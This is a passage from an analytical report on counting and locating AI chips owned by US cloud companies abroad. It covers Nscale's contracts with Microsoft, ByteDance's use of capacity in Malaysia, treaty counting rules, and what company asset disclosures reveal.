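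Google, Amazon and Microsoft are building data centers in Malaysia. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, list them among the main clients of the construction companies they follow. Oracle rents space. A person familiar with DayOne, a data center company based in Singapore, told The Straits Times that four of its five largest customers, including Oracle, were from outside Asia. YTL International, a Malaysian company with links to Nvidia, has confirmed that it rents space to American hyperscalers, without naming them. None of these statements includes a number of chips.

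The American share of Malaysia's AI computing is disputed. Several industry and government sources told The Straits Times that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, leases about 90% of the computing capacity in Johor, the state with roughly 60% of the country's data centers. That would leave about 10% for all other companies, including the five US ones. But the person familiar with DayOne put TikTok's share of the company's customer bookings at under 40%, and said that TikTok used the space for ordinary processors. Both figures could be right if the 90% refers to chips running now and the 40% to space booked for later years, or the 90% may be too high. Malaysia is drafting a law that would make operators disclose the GPUs they import, but until it passes, these claims are hard to test.

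Semafor reports that Microsoft's Smith has announced investments of around $2 billion to $4 billion each in Indonesia, France and the United Kingdom. The UAE figures show that such sums are a poor guide to the number of chips.

### Chips that Microsoft rents in Europe

In Europe the published numbers are much larger, but the chips behind them belong to someone else. Nscale, a British cloud company that rents out GPUs, announced three European projects for Microsoft in 2025:

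- about 12,600 GB300 GPUs at Sines in Portugal, from the first quarter of 2026
- about 23,000 GB300 GPUs at Loughton, near London, from the first quarter of 2027
- about 52,000 GB300 GPUs at Narvik in northern Norway, through a joint venture with the Norwegian industrial group Aker

Nscale then promised two larger additions, both of Nvidia's next-generation Rubin GPUs. In April Nscale (2026) announced more than 30,000 at Narvik, for delivery in 2027. In May Nscale (2026) announced more than 66,000 at Sines, starting in late 2027.

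In these contracts, Nscale or its partner supplies the computing, and Microsoft pays to use it and resells it through its Azure cloud service. A count by owner should therefore list the chips at Sines as British, though they are in Portugal and an American company sells time on them. If Nscale buys its servers from Dell, one of its investors, the revenue goes in the US line of Nvidia's table.

Chips can also change owners without moving. By April 2026 Nscale had announced that it was absorbing its joint venture with Aker and was describing the new work at Narvik as solely its own. A declaration that had assigned half of the Narvik chips to a Norwegian owner would then have needed correcting.

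A list of AI chips in Britain compiled in early 2026 would probably have included 23,000 Microsoft GPUs planned for Loughton. Microsoft withdrew from the project in October 2026 because of problems with the power supply, Orru reports. *Microsoft scraps UK data centre deal with Nscale, Telegraph says* (The Business Times) summarizes a Telegraph report that the authorities had told Nscale not to expect grid power there until the 2030s. Nscale says it still intends to build at Loughton and is looking for other sources of power.

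About 25,000 of Nscale's 461,000 GPUs, or 5%, were active on August 31, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026), which cites the company's filing for a stock market listing. ServerNews' *Сдача ЦОД Nscale в норвежском Глом-фьорде отложена на полгода* reports from the same filing that Nscale's five working data centers had a total capacity of 55 megawatts. That is 2.2 kilowatts per active GPU, the same as the plan for Loughton.

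At this ratio, the 52,000 GB300s at Narvik would draw about 113 megawatts, twice the capacity of all Nscale's working sites together, so most of the chips cannot have been running at the end of August. The 12,600 at Sines would need only about 27 megawatts, and Nscale's announcement in May refers to their deployment in the first building, so they may well have been in use. The Narvik campus has a planned capacity of 230 megawatts, enough for both the GB300s and the 30,000 Rubin chips, so the second order looks like an addition to the first rather than a replacement.

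The 25,000 active GPUs are a loose upper limit on the number Microsoft could have been renting from Nscale in Europe that day, because they include GPUs in the United States and GPUs for other customers, such as Anthropic. Microsoft and Anthropic together account for around 85% of the value of Nscale's contracts. If all 25,000 were GB300 GPUs, at about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, they would total about 63,000 H100-equivalents.

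The Business Times reports that Nscale's "flagship site in Norway" is six months late, with 6.4 of 30 megawatts running. ServerNews identifies the site as Glomfjord, about 200 kilometers south of Narvik, where a transformer fire and cooling system leaks added to the difficulties. The delay is therefore not evidence about Microsoft's chips at Narvik.

Nscale's contracts are well documented because it is a young company that needs investors and has to file a prospectus. Chips that Microsoft buys for its own European data centers get less publicity. *Microsoft's AI buildout* (Hess, 2026) puts the number of Microsoft's new data centers at 88 at the time of its July 2026 results, whereas the company's own chip count for the UAE covers only one country. Google has built data centers in Ireland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark and Finland over the past two decades, and Amazon and Oracle sell cloud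 services from several European countries. However, a cloud company can fill an existing building with accelerators without announcing it.

### Japan, India and Meta's sites

Microsoft pledged $2.9 billion over two years for Japan in April 2024, and has also announced $3 billion over two years for cloud and AI infrastructure in India. In October 2025 Google announced about $15 billion over five years for an AI hub at Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast. Both countries therefore very likely have, or will soon have, a substantial number of American-owned AI chips. Like the UAE pledge, these pledges also cover land, buildings and networks, so they can't be used to count the chips.

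Little is documented about Meta's AI chips abroad beyond the locations of its data centers. It has its own in Luleå, Sweden; Odense, Denmark; Clonee, Ireland; and Singapore. Meta built these sites to run Facebook and its other apps, and the two giant AI projects it announced in 2025 are in Ohio and Louisiana, so a reasonable guess is that most of its 2.3 million H100-equivalents are in the United States. But recommending posts and choosing advertisements also takes accelerators, and Meta may well do some of that work close to its European and Asian users.

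Meta also has less reason than the others to publish locations, since it has few outside customers who need to know which chips are where.

### The threatened tax

On November 20, 2026, President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centers abroad (Mollman 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He first said, "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries", then said they could if they paid "a tremendous tax". He argued that China would otherwise "take all of them". He also said his administration would not permit a proposed data center in Finland, and acknowledged that he had not yet told his officials about the plan.

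Trump's proposed tax on US tech companies that build AI data centers abroad is not yet a policy. He gave no details of enforcement, according to the Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, and left open whether existing sites would pay, according to Business Today's *‘Tremendous tax’*. He also did not name a legal power for imposing it. Congress has the constitutional power to tax, as IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) notes, and Democrats won both chambers in the November elections.

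A tax would probably affect who owns the chips abroad as well as how many there are. The companies would still have foreign customers who want their data nearby or whose laws require it. Unless the tax also covered rented capacity, a company like Microsoft would have a reason to rent from foreign firms such as Nscale or G42 instead of building. The same chips could then serve the same customers from the same country, but under foreign ownership. Companies would also have a reason to say less about their foreign sites, which they have so far advertised to please host governments.

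Voters backed limits on data centers in 53 of the 54 local ballot measures decided by November 20, according to Ballotpedia figures that IBTimes UK cites. Kenanga's analysts expect that hyperscalers facing such resistance at home may build in Malaysia instead.

### Documented chips by country

The table lists the chip numbers that companies have published, along with sites where only a company's presence is known. It gives H100-equivalents for GB300 and older chips.

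| Country | Company using the chips | Owner of the chips | Published quantity | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Microsoft | Microsoft | 21,500 A100-equivalents | 6,800 | Installed by November 2025 |
| UAE | Microsoft | Microsoft | 60,400 A100-equivalents (GB300) | 12,700–19,000 | Licensed September 2025, delivery unconfirmed |
| UAE | Amazon | Amazon | None | – | One zone lost, two under repair |
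| UAE | Oracle and partners | Unclear | None (first phase 200 MW) | – | Planned |
| Bahrain | Amazon | Amazon | None | – | Region unavailable since April 2026 |
| Qatar, Saudi Arabia | Microsoft, Google | The same companies | None | – | Cloud regions; Microsoft's Saudi region due late 2026 |
| Malaysia | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle | Probably the same companies | None | – | Some running, some under construction |
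| Portugal | Microsoft | Nscale | 12,600 GB300 | 32,000 | Probably running |
| Portugal | Microsoft | Nscale | 66,000 Rubin | – | Due from late 2027 |
| Norway | Microsoft | Nscale | 52,000 GB300 | 131,000 | Mostly not running in August 2026 |
| Norway | Microsoft | Nscale | 30,000 Rubin | – | Due 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Microsoft | Nscale | 23,000 GB300 | 58,000 | Microsoft withdrew October 2026 |
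| Sweden, Denmark, Ireland, Singapore | Meta | Meta | None | – | Data centers running, AI chips unknown |
| Japan, India | Microsoft, Google | Probably the same companies | None | – | Investment pledges |

The table is very incomplete. The only chips in it that one of the five companies both owns and has confirmed as installed are Microsoft's 6,800 H100-equivalents in the UAE. They make up about 0.2% of the just under 3.5 million that Microsoft owned at the end of 2025. If a tenth of Microsoft's chips were abroad, which is only a guess to give a sense of scale, the confirmed chips would be 2% of those abroad. Adding the licensed GB300s would raise that to between 6% and 7%.

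The table omits almost all the chips that the five companies own, because companies don't have to publish where they put them. It also overstates the number of rented chips, because Nscale advertised contracts years before it had machines to deliver. The GB300 and Rubin figures for Europe add up to more than 180,000 GPUs for Microsoft, but at most 25,000 were active in August 2026. More figures for single sites probably exist, especially in Japan and India, but they would fill only a few cells and raise the same doubts about ownership and delivery.

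## Which country should such a chip be counted under?

A declaration could list the chips that Microsoft rents from Nscale at Sines under Portugal, Britain or the United States, depending on the counting rule. Counting by territory assigns a chip to the country where it stands, counting by owner to the country of the company that owns it, and counting by user to the country of the company that runs work on it. Location, ownership and use each give a government a different kind of power over the chip.

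### Counting by territory

The host state has physical access to the chips, so it can send inspectors into a data center, seize the servers or order the grid operator to cut the power without another government's help. The location is also easy to establish, since a building stands in only one country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes territory as the usual ground on which governments claim jurisdiction over data centers. Malaysia used this authority in July 2025, when it introduced a permit requirement to stop traders from sending high-performance US chips on to other countries, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*.

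Access to the building does not give the host country access to the computing. Microsoft could remotely close accounts and withdraw encryption keys, leaving officials in Abu Dhabi with racks they might struggle to use. A host can also agree to give up its access to the building. Since 2019 Estonia has kept copies of core government databases in a Luxembourg data center that Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian approval, EnterpriseAM reports. No Gulf state has such a "digital embassy" yet. If one held AI chips, the host would have no right to inspect them.

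### Counting by owner

A chip could be counted under its owner's country because that country's government can give orders to the company, which controls the software, staff and records. The US government could order Microsoft to remotely cut off a customer in Abu Dhabi. Richardson and colleagues note that both the United States and China have laws compelling their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Counting by owner would also take less work, because five companies own most of the chips and each should have its own equipment records.

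Whether chips are counted by owner or by territory matters a great deal outside the United States. Richardson and colleagues used public sources to compile 775 existing and planned data center projects in other countries, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, and 56% by value among projects reported to involve AI. The researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the total value, and American companies operated 75% of the rest.

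Those percentages are at best a rough guide to chips, because investment is a poor measure of the number of accelerators, as in the case of Microsoft's spending in the UAE. Operators also don't always own the hardware. Equinix, for example, is one of the American companies that the researchers treated as operators by default, but it mostly rents space to customers who bring their own servers.

US export law already contains an owner test. On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, confirmed that advanced chips need a license if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement applies wherever the buyer operates, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. A subsidiary of China's ByteDance would therefore need a license to buy such chips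 for its own data center in Malaysia.

A government's legal claim over a company does not guarantee control of the company's chips. Several governments may claim authority over the same data center, and Richardson and colleagues point out that which one prevails depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements. If the Emirati government forbade Microsoft's local staff to carry out an American order, Microsoft would have to break one country's law or the other's.

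### Counting by user

The user gets the computing, which most proposals to limit AI are concerned with. Once a developer has trained a model on rented chips in Malaysia, it can copy the model to Beijing or California over the internet and no longer needs the chips. A count by owner would also miss some of the most important developers. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic 1.19 million, nearly all of them owned by other companies.

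Counting chips by user is much harder than counting the chips themselves. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its capacity over time, yet Epoch AI's 90% range for it still runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. The range for Google DeepMind is 1.0 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. The middle estimates for the five developers that Epoch AI covers add up to 6.1 million, or 31% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then. Anyone counting by user would have to divide the remaining 69% among advertising systems, research institutes and a very large number of cloud customers.

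An agreement would also have to define the user. At Sines, the user could be Microsoft, a customer that buys time from Microsoft, or the people who use that customer's chatbot. The most workable choice is probably the company that decides which programs run, since it could start or stop a training run. The agreement would still have to assign that company a nationality. DeepMind, for example, has its head office in London and an American parent, so a count by user would need the same ownership test as a count by owner.

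### Three real clusters

The rules give different answers for three clusters that companies or journalists have described in some detail.

| Cluster | H100-equivalents | By territory | By owner | By user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Abu Dhabi | 6,800 installed | UAE | United States | Microsoft and its customers, nationalities unpublished |
| Core42, New York State | 72,000 | United States | UAE | Core42's customers, nationalities unpublished |
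| Aolani, Malaysia | about 90,000 planned | Malaysia | Singapore, the Cayman Islands or another country | China |

Microsoft's chips in Abu Dhabi are the simplest case of American-owned chips abroad. The Emirati government could switch them off, and so could Microsoft on orders from Washington. Nobody outside Microsoft knows how much of the computing goes to Emirati customers, so a count by user could assign any share of the cluster to the UAE.

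Core42, the cloud unit of G42, has the opposite arrangement. It describes itself as headquartered in the UAE, with deployments across the United States and Europe. Its largest documented American site is at Lake Mariner, near Buffalo, where it has expanded its cluster from 18 to 60 megawatts, using AMD and Nvidia chips. The landlord, TeraWulf (2026), reported 60 megawatts operational for Core42 at the end of March, but this may mean only that the power and cooling were ready. A drone video from May 8 showed no moving fans on one of the two buildings, though satellite images showed both operating in July. Epoch AI estimates that the site holds about 72,000 H100-equivalents and cost $2.2 billion.

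If Core42 owns the chips in its rented halls, as seems likely, counting these two clusters by owner instead of by territory would raise the UAE's total from 6,800 to 72,000 H100-equivalents and lower the United States' total from 72,000 to 6,800, the opposite of the usual expectation. Core42 has further American sites in Texas, California and Minnesota, according to W.Media's *Core42 expands Buffalo, NY capacity by 42 MW* (2026).

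Lake Mariner is small next to what American companies probably have abroad. If only a tenth of the five largest companies' chips were abroad, they would provide about 19 times as much computing as Lake Mariner. Counting by owner would therefore very likely raise the American total. It would also include the chips that smaller American companies, such as CoreWeave and xAI, own in the US, so the US share by owner must be well above the five companies' 71%. The US share by territory is about 72%.

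Host countries without large AI companies of their own would lose the most if chips were no longer counted by territory. Portugal would go from 32,000 H100-equivalents at Sines to none, whether the agreement counted chips by owner or by user. In Malaysia, counting by owner would assign the chips at American-owned sites to the United States, and counting by user would assign China whatever share of Malaysia's chips ByteDance rents.

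### A Malaysian cluster with an uncertain owner

Aolani, a cloud company, planned to install about 36,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Malaysia for ByteDance to use. The plan, first reported by the Wall Street Journal, called for 500 racks of 72 chips at a cost of around $2.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, the chips equal about 90,000 H100s. Aolani then had about $100 million worth of hardware, and it was not clear who was paying for the rest.

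Nvidia did not object. A company spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the export rules allow clouds outside controlled countries "by design". ByteDance would have needed a license to buy the chips, but Aolani could usually buy them for Malaysia without one and rent them out. US controls depended on the chips' owner and destination, not on who rented them, so a Chinese company could use chips that it was not allowed to own.

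Even the owner's nationality is uncertain. Aolani calls itself Singapore-founded and its investors include the Singapore venture capital firm K3 Ventures, but its holding company is in the Cayman Islands, The Decoder reports. If an agreement used the holding company's place of incorporation, the chips would count toward the total for the Cayman Islands, a British overseas territory, and Britain could have to declare 90,000 H100-equivalents that no British company had bought or used. An agreement that used the head office would probably assign them to Singapore. One that used the nationality of most shareholders would require a shareholder list, which Aolani has not published.

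ByteDance's position seems clearer, because Aolani said that its customers do not own the chips or have claims over them. But ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China and has AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. Engineers in California might run jobs in Malaysia for a video app whose customers are in Brazil. Counting that work as Chinese makes sense only if the agreement goes by where the company using the chips has its headquarters.

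The cluster may also have changed since the first reports. In September, Aolani (2026) announced 22,000 more GPUs for Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, which would bring its total to over 48,000. All its earlier deployments would then account for about 26,000, fewer than the 36,000 planned for ByteDance alone. The original order may have shrunk, or the new GPUs may include part of it. Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026) reports that in October Aolani signed letters of intent for another 500 megawatts in Malaysia, to serve customers including "global hyperscalers". If those customers include American companies, anyone counting chips by user would have to split Aolani's between China and the United States, and revise the split whenever a contract changed.

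### Chips that could change nationality without moving

G42 and Core42 could soon legally become American companies. In July 2026 BIS allowed them to receive advanced chips in the UAE without a license. In the explanatory part of the rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, BIS wrote that they would have to apply again to keep this status if they failed to "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027. Under the binding text, however, the authorization expires on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Read literally, this means G42 could become American before then and still lose its license-free access.

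BIS did not define a US company. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export control experts had never seen such a condition and didn't know whether to take it seriously. The article suggests several ways in which G42 might meet it, and they would have different effects on a count by owner:

- G42 could incorporate in an American state. Its chips would then be American by place of incorporation, but they would remain Emirati by ultimate parent if the same Abu Dhabi shareholders stayed in control through a holding company there.
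- G42 could sell a majority to an American company. The chips would be American by almost any test. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority.
- G42 could put its most sensitive operations under a separate, American-controlled board. Only the chips in that unit would have a claim to be American.

A majority sale could move a lot of computing from the Emirati total to the American one. Lake Mariner accounts for 72,000 H100-equivalents, and the United States has also approved G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, or about 88,000 more H100-equivalents. If all of those chips had arrived by the time of the sale, about 160,000 H100-equivalents would move between the two totals, while a count by territory would not change.

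G42 has reasons to avoid this. It markets "sovereign AI" to governments that want their data outside foreign jurisdiction, and US law enforcement can use a warrant to get data that a US company holds anywhere. June Park, a political economist whom EnterpriseAM interviewed in October, expected Abu Dhabi to try to keep its status without restructuring. G42 says only that it already has substantial ties to the United States.

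Any agreement that counted chips by owner would need a procedure for changes of control. States could report each change as if it were an export, with a date and a list of the chips affected. Otherwise a government could lower its count by arranging for a friendly foreign company to buy a cluster shortly before a declaration and sell it back afterwards.

### How nuclear and chemical agreements settled the question

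Treaty negotiators have dealt with foreign-owned material before. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, its model for safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, covers civilian nuclear material in a state's territory, under its jurisdiction, or under its control "anywhere". It does not mention ownership. Uranium that a French company stores in Japan comes under Japan's agreement because it is in Japan. The word "anywhere" extends a state's duty to activities it controls outside its borders.

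Under this wording, two states could be responsible for the same material, one because of its territory and the other because of its control. The accounting procedures in the IAEA text limit this overlap when material crosses a border. The agency ends safeguards under the sender's agreement once the receiving state has assumed responsibility, and it keeps a record of each transfer. National accounting systems must also have procedures for reviewing differences between the shipper's and the receiver's measurements. Inspectors can therefore compare two records of each shipment, while one state at a time is responsible for the material.

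*Article III* of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state to declare any chemical weapons that it "owns or possesses", as well as any in places under its jurisdiction or control. If a state owned weapons in a depot abroad that the host country controlled, both states would have to declare them.

The convention also covers sites such as foreign military bases, which are on the host's territory but under another state's control. The host must report weapons there that another state owns and possesses. The OPCW's *A. Declarations*, part of the convention's annex on verification, requires the host to arrange with the other state for the declarations to be made, and to explain why if it can't. When one state has abandoned weapons in another, both must declare them. States also had to declare transfers since 1946 of more than one tonne per chemical per year, giving the supplier, the recipient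 and, as precisely as possible, the current location.

A chip agreement could borrow most of this. The rule for foreign bases would suit a digital embassy, since the host would have to report that the site existed even if its inspectors could not go in. The phrase "owns or possesses" would need changing because it refers to states. Governments owned the chemical stockpiles, but Microsoft's chips in Abu Dhabi do not belong to the US government. Negotiators would have to write something like "owned by companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in the state", and decide how to treat firms like Aolani.

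Neither agreement has a real equivalent of a count by user. Anyone who uses plutonium or nerve agent must physically possess it, so counting by location and possession was enough. A company can use a chip remotely from another country, and the agreements give no guidance on how to count that use.

### Matching two declarations of the same chip

If both the host and the owner's state declare each chip, a chip that one of them omits can still appear on the other's list. The price is that most foreign-owned chips appear twice, so the parties have to find the duplicates before they add anything up:

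chips in total = chips on the host's list + chips on the owner state's list − chips on both lists

Suppose the UAE lists 30,000 chips as American-owned, the United States lists 28,000 chips as located in the UAE, and 27,000 serial numbers appear on both lists. The total is then 30,000 + 28,000 − 27,000 = 31,000 chips. Adding the two lists without matching them would give 58,000, almost twice the correct figure.

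Comparing serial numbers also reveals errors that totals hide. Here 4,000 chips need explaining, because 3,000 appear only on the Emirati list and 1,000 only on the American one, yet the totals of 30,000 and 28,000 differ by only 2,000. Some of the 3,000 may belong to an Emirati landlord whom an official mistook for an American company. Some of the 1,000 may still be in transit, or somebody may have taken them to another country. Counting only by territory would have missed the 1,000, and counting only by owner would have missed the 3,000.

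Comparing the two governments' declarations is much less useful if both get their lists from the same place. If Microsoft sent one spreadsheet to Washington and Abu Dhabi, any chips it left out would be missing from both declarations, and the two would still match. At least one government would need its own source, such as customs entries or a site visit.

The parties could also record each chip's location, main user, owner and the owner's ultimate parent company. They could then calculate a national total under any of the rules, and use different rules for different clauses of one agreement. The user's identity would be the hardest to collect, and cloud companies would probably resist giving it to a foreign government.

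### Which rule suits which agreement

A cap on training needs to count chips by user. Existing training thresholds work roughly this way, since *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that they put the obligations on the developer. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set one of 10^26. If a cap on China counted chips by territory or by owner, ByteDance's computing at Aolani would fall outside it. The 36,000 chips in that cluster can each perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at a third of peak speed they would reach the US order's threshold in about 39 days.

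A limit on users would be hard to enforce without also counting chips by territory. Operators can switch chips from answering questions to training without moving them, and a tenant can work under another company's name. If inspectors know how many chips are at a site, they can at least calculate the most training anyone could have done there and compare that with what users report.

If the aim is to let governments stop AI computing in an emergency, it is better to count chips by the country they are in. That country can cut the electricity even if the owner refuses to cooperate or nobody can establish who the owner is. Malaysia could cut power to Aolani's chips at once. China could order ByteDance to stop using them, but Aolani could then rent them to somebody else. A shutdown agreement would also benefit from a list of chips by owner, because the owner's government might be able to stop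 them if the host country would not. For example, Washington might be able to stop Microsoft's chips in Abu Dhabi if the UAE would not.

Trade deals usually set who may buy chips and who must invest, so applying them requires knowing a chip's owner and often its location. Under a partnership between the United States and the UAE, for example, the UAE must invest a dollar in AI infrastructure in the United States for each dollar it puts into Middle Eastern data centers built on American technology, according to Middle East AI News' *Core42 expands US AI compute with 42MW Buffalo expansion*. Core42's spending at Lake Mariner in New York counts toward that requirement because the company is Emirati and the site is in the United States. If G42 became a US company to keep its access to chips, the two governments would have to decide whether its later spending in New York still counted as Emirati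 investment.

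## What do the cloud companies' own accounts show about location?

The cloud companies' equipment records are private. The closest public substitute is a short table in each company's annual report that splits its long-lived assets, such as land, buildings and servers it expects to use for years, between the United States and the rest of the world. American accounting rules require this split and require a company to name any foreign country where its assets are material. The rules set no percentage for "material", so companies choose their own thresholds.

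Microsoft, Oracle (2026), Amazon (2026) and Alphabet, Google's parent company, all publish such a table. Two pages on opencapital.sh, a financial data site, fill gaps for earlier years and for Meta. *United States — Total long-lived assets* covers Alphabet, and *Rest of the world — Long-Lived Assets* covers Meta. The figures below are in billions of dollars for three successive year-ends, oldest first.

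| Company | Year-ends | Inside the US ($bn) | Outside the US ($bn) | Share outside | Foreign countries named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | June 2024, 2025, 2026 | 186.1, 230.1, 300.4 | 115.3, 141.8, 175.2 | 38%, 38%, 37% | None |
| Alphabet | Dec. 2023, 2024, 2025 | 110.1, 139.0, 195.3 | 38.4, 45.6, 66.5 | 26%, 25%, 25% | None |
| Amazon | Dec. 2023, 2024, 2025 | 196.0, 241.6, 321.9 | 80.7, 87.2, 121.2 | 29%, 27%, 27% | None |
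| Meta | Dec. 2023, 2024, 2025 | at least 78.6, 102.6, 153.0 | 17.9, 18.8, 23.4 | at most 19%, 15%, 13% | None |
| Oracle | May 2024, 2025, 2026 | 24.8, 45.4, 102.7 | 7.5, 14.7, 30.5 | 23%, 24%, 23% | UK 3.9, Japan 3.2, Germany 2.4 (May 2026) |

Alphabet's foreign figure for 2023 is the $148.4 billion of property, equipment and operating leases on its balance sheet minus the US figure. Meta's US figures are its total property and equipment minus the foreign figure. They leave out Meta's operating leases, so the US figures are minimums and the foreign shares are maximums.

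Foreign assets grew at all five companies over the two years, by 30% at Meta and about 50% at Amazon and Microsoft, and they quadrupled at Oracle. Meta was the only company whose foreign share fell by much. The other four kept building abroad at close to the rate they built at home, while AI drove most of the growth in their spending. In 2025, 30% of the increase in Amazon's assets and 27% of the increase in Alphabet's were outside the United States.

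Exchange rates account for some of the $34 billion increase in Amazon's foreign assets. A euro was worth about $1.04 at the end of 2024 and about $1.17 a year later, so a data center carried at €10 billion on a European subsidiary's books would have gone from $10.4 billion to $11.7 billion with no new machines. If all of Amazon's foreign assets had been in euros, the exchange rate alone would have added about $11 billion, a third of the increase.

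### What each company means by location

Microsoft's table has the highest foreign share and is the least useful for locating machines. Microsoft classifies its assets "by the location of the controlling statutory company", meaning the legal entity that controls them. A rack in Ohio owned by an Irish subsidiary would be listed under "Other countries", and a rack in Oslo owned by a Delaware company would be listed under the United States. Classifying by physical location would give the same result if a local subsidiary owns each data center, as is common, but the annual report doesn't show how often that is true.

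The total also includes large non-physical assets, because Microsoft leaves out only financial instruments and tax assets. One of these is goodwill, the part of an acquisition's price that exceeds the value of the acquired company's identifiable assets. On the June 2025 balance sheet, property and equipment ($205.0 billion), operating leases ($24.8 billion), goodwill ($119.5 billion) and other intangible assets ($22.6 billion) add up to $371.9 billion, which matches the table's total to the million. Goodwill and other intangibles, much of them from buying companies such as LinkedIn and Activision Blizzard, made up 38% of that total.

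Microsoft's table allows the foreign share of its property and leases to be anywhere from 0% to 62%, though neither extreme is believable. The share would be 62% if American companies in the group held all the goodwill and intangibles, because the whole foreign line of $141.8 billion would then be property and leases, and it would be 0% if foreign companies held them all.

The year-to-year change is a little more informative, because goodwill barely changes unless Microsoft buys a company. In fiscal 2026 the table's total grew by $103.6 billion, of which $33.3 billion, or 32%, belonged to foreign companies in the group. That share still reflects legal ownership, but it is probably closer to the foreign share of new buildings and equipment.

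Amazon and Alphabet use narrower categories, which include property, equipment and operating leases but not goodwill. Both divide these assets into US and non-US without explaining how they decide where an asset is. Amazon's nine significant subsidiaries are all incorporated in Delaware, Nevada or Arizona, so if Amazon sorted its assets as Microsoft does, much of what those subsidiaries own abroad would count as American. But Amazon reports 27% of its property outside the United States, so it either sorts by physical location or holds a great deal through smaller foreign subsidiaries.

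Oracle also excludes goodwill and intangibles, saying it is impracticable to assign them to "specific geographic locations". This suggests that the remaining assets do have such locations, though Oracle doesn't explain how it determines them. Official guidance on the accounting standard describes long-lived assets as hard assets that a company cannot readily remove. That description fits a building better than an AI rack, which technicians could crate and ship in days.

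Most countries fall below the thresholds for being named in the accounts. Amazon would name a foreign country only if it held at least 10% of the total, or $44.3 billion at the end of 2025. At $40,000 per H100, $44.3 billion would buy about 1.1 million H100s, so nearly half of Amazon's 2.5 million H100-equivalents could in theory be in one foreign country that its accounts do not name. Microsoft's threshold is also 10%, or $47.6 billion, about ten times what it had spent on data centers and equipment in the UAE by the end of 2025. Amazon's accounts give more detail about sales, with separate figures for Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan.

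Oracle names every country that provides more than 3% of its revenue in any of the three years, so the list depends on where its customers are. A country with a huge data center and few local customers would be counted under "other countries", which accounts for most of Oracle's foreign growth. That line rose from $7.8 billion to $21.0 billion in fiscal 2026, while the three named countries together rose from $6.9 billion to $9.5 billion. The $21.0 billion includes any Oracle equipment in Malaysia or the UAE.

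### Why the dollars are a poor stand-in for chips

The tables by country don't separate servers from buildings. Amazon and Meta do separate them elsewhere in their accounts, but only for the whole world. Amazon and Meta listed the following at the end of 2025:

| Property and equipment, end of 2025 | Amazon ($bn) | Meta ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and network equipment | 172.5 | 98.0 |
| Land, buildings and leasehold improvements | 155.1 | 67.6 |
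| Construction in progress | 71.7 | 50.5 |
| Finance leases | in the lines above | 8.2 |
| Other equipment and assets | 134.7 | 9.4 |
| Total at cost | 534.1 | 233.7 |
| Depreciation so far | −177.1 | −57.3 |
| Net value | 357.0 | 176.4 |

Servers and network equipment make up only 32% of Amazon's property at cost and 42% of Meta's, and that category includes ordinary servers, storage, switches and cables as well as AI chips. Amazon's other property includes warehouses, vans and sorting machines, but these don't seem to be what raises its foreign share. Amazon's retail business outside North America accounted for $4.9 billion of the company's $20.4 billion in retail depreciation in 2025, or 24%, which is below the 27% foreign share for the whole company. The true foreign share of retail is somewhat higher, because Amazon counts Canada and Mexico as North America.

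Construction in progress covers unfinished buildings and equipment that is not yet in service. In 2025 it grew by half at Amazon and nearly doubled at Meta. A company that has paid for 10,000 chips and stored them in a warehouse until it has the power to run them would list them here at full cost.

Depreciation distorts comparisons between old and new clusters. Suppose a company buys two clusters of 10,000 H100s for $400 million each, installs one at the start of 2023 and the other at the end of 2025, and writes servers off evenly over five years. At the end of 2025, the older cluster has a book value of $160 million and the newer one $400 million, though they can do the same amount of work. By 2028, the older cluster would have a book value of zero and would no longer affect the table, even if it were still running at full load.

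Leases add to the confusion because both operating leases, which resemble ordinary rent, and finance leases, which resemble buying in installments, put an asset on the tenant's balance sheet. Amazon leases data centers, servers and network equipment as well as warehouses and aircraft, according to the lease note that edgar.tools reproduces. By the end of 2025, it had acquired equipment costing $55.6 billion under finance leases and had written off $40.4 billion of that cost. Its table by country also includes operating leases, which account for $86.1 billion of the $443.1 billion total.

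Microsoft's contracts with Nscale may or may not count as leases. Under US accounting rules, a contract is a lease if the customer controls the use of identified equipment. If the contract for the 12,600 chips at Sines is a lease, Microsoft lists its right to use the chips as an asset, and Nscale may go on listing the chips themselves. If it is not, Microsoft records only a running cost, and the chips never enter its table. Adding up the two companies' assets could therefore count the Sines chips once or twice, depending on the wording of a contract that neither company has published in full.

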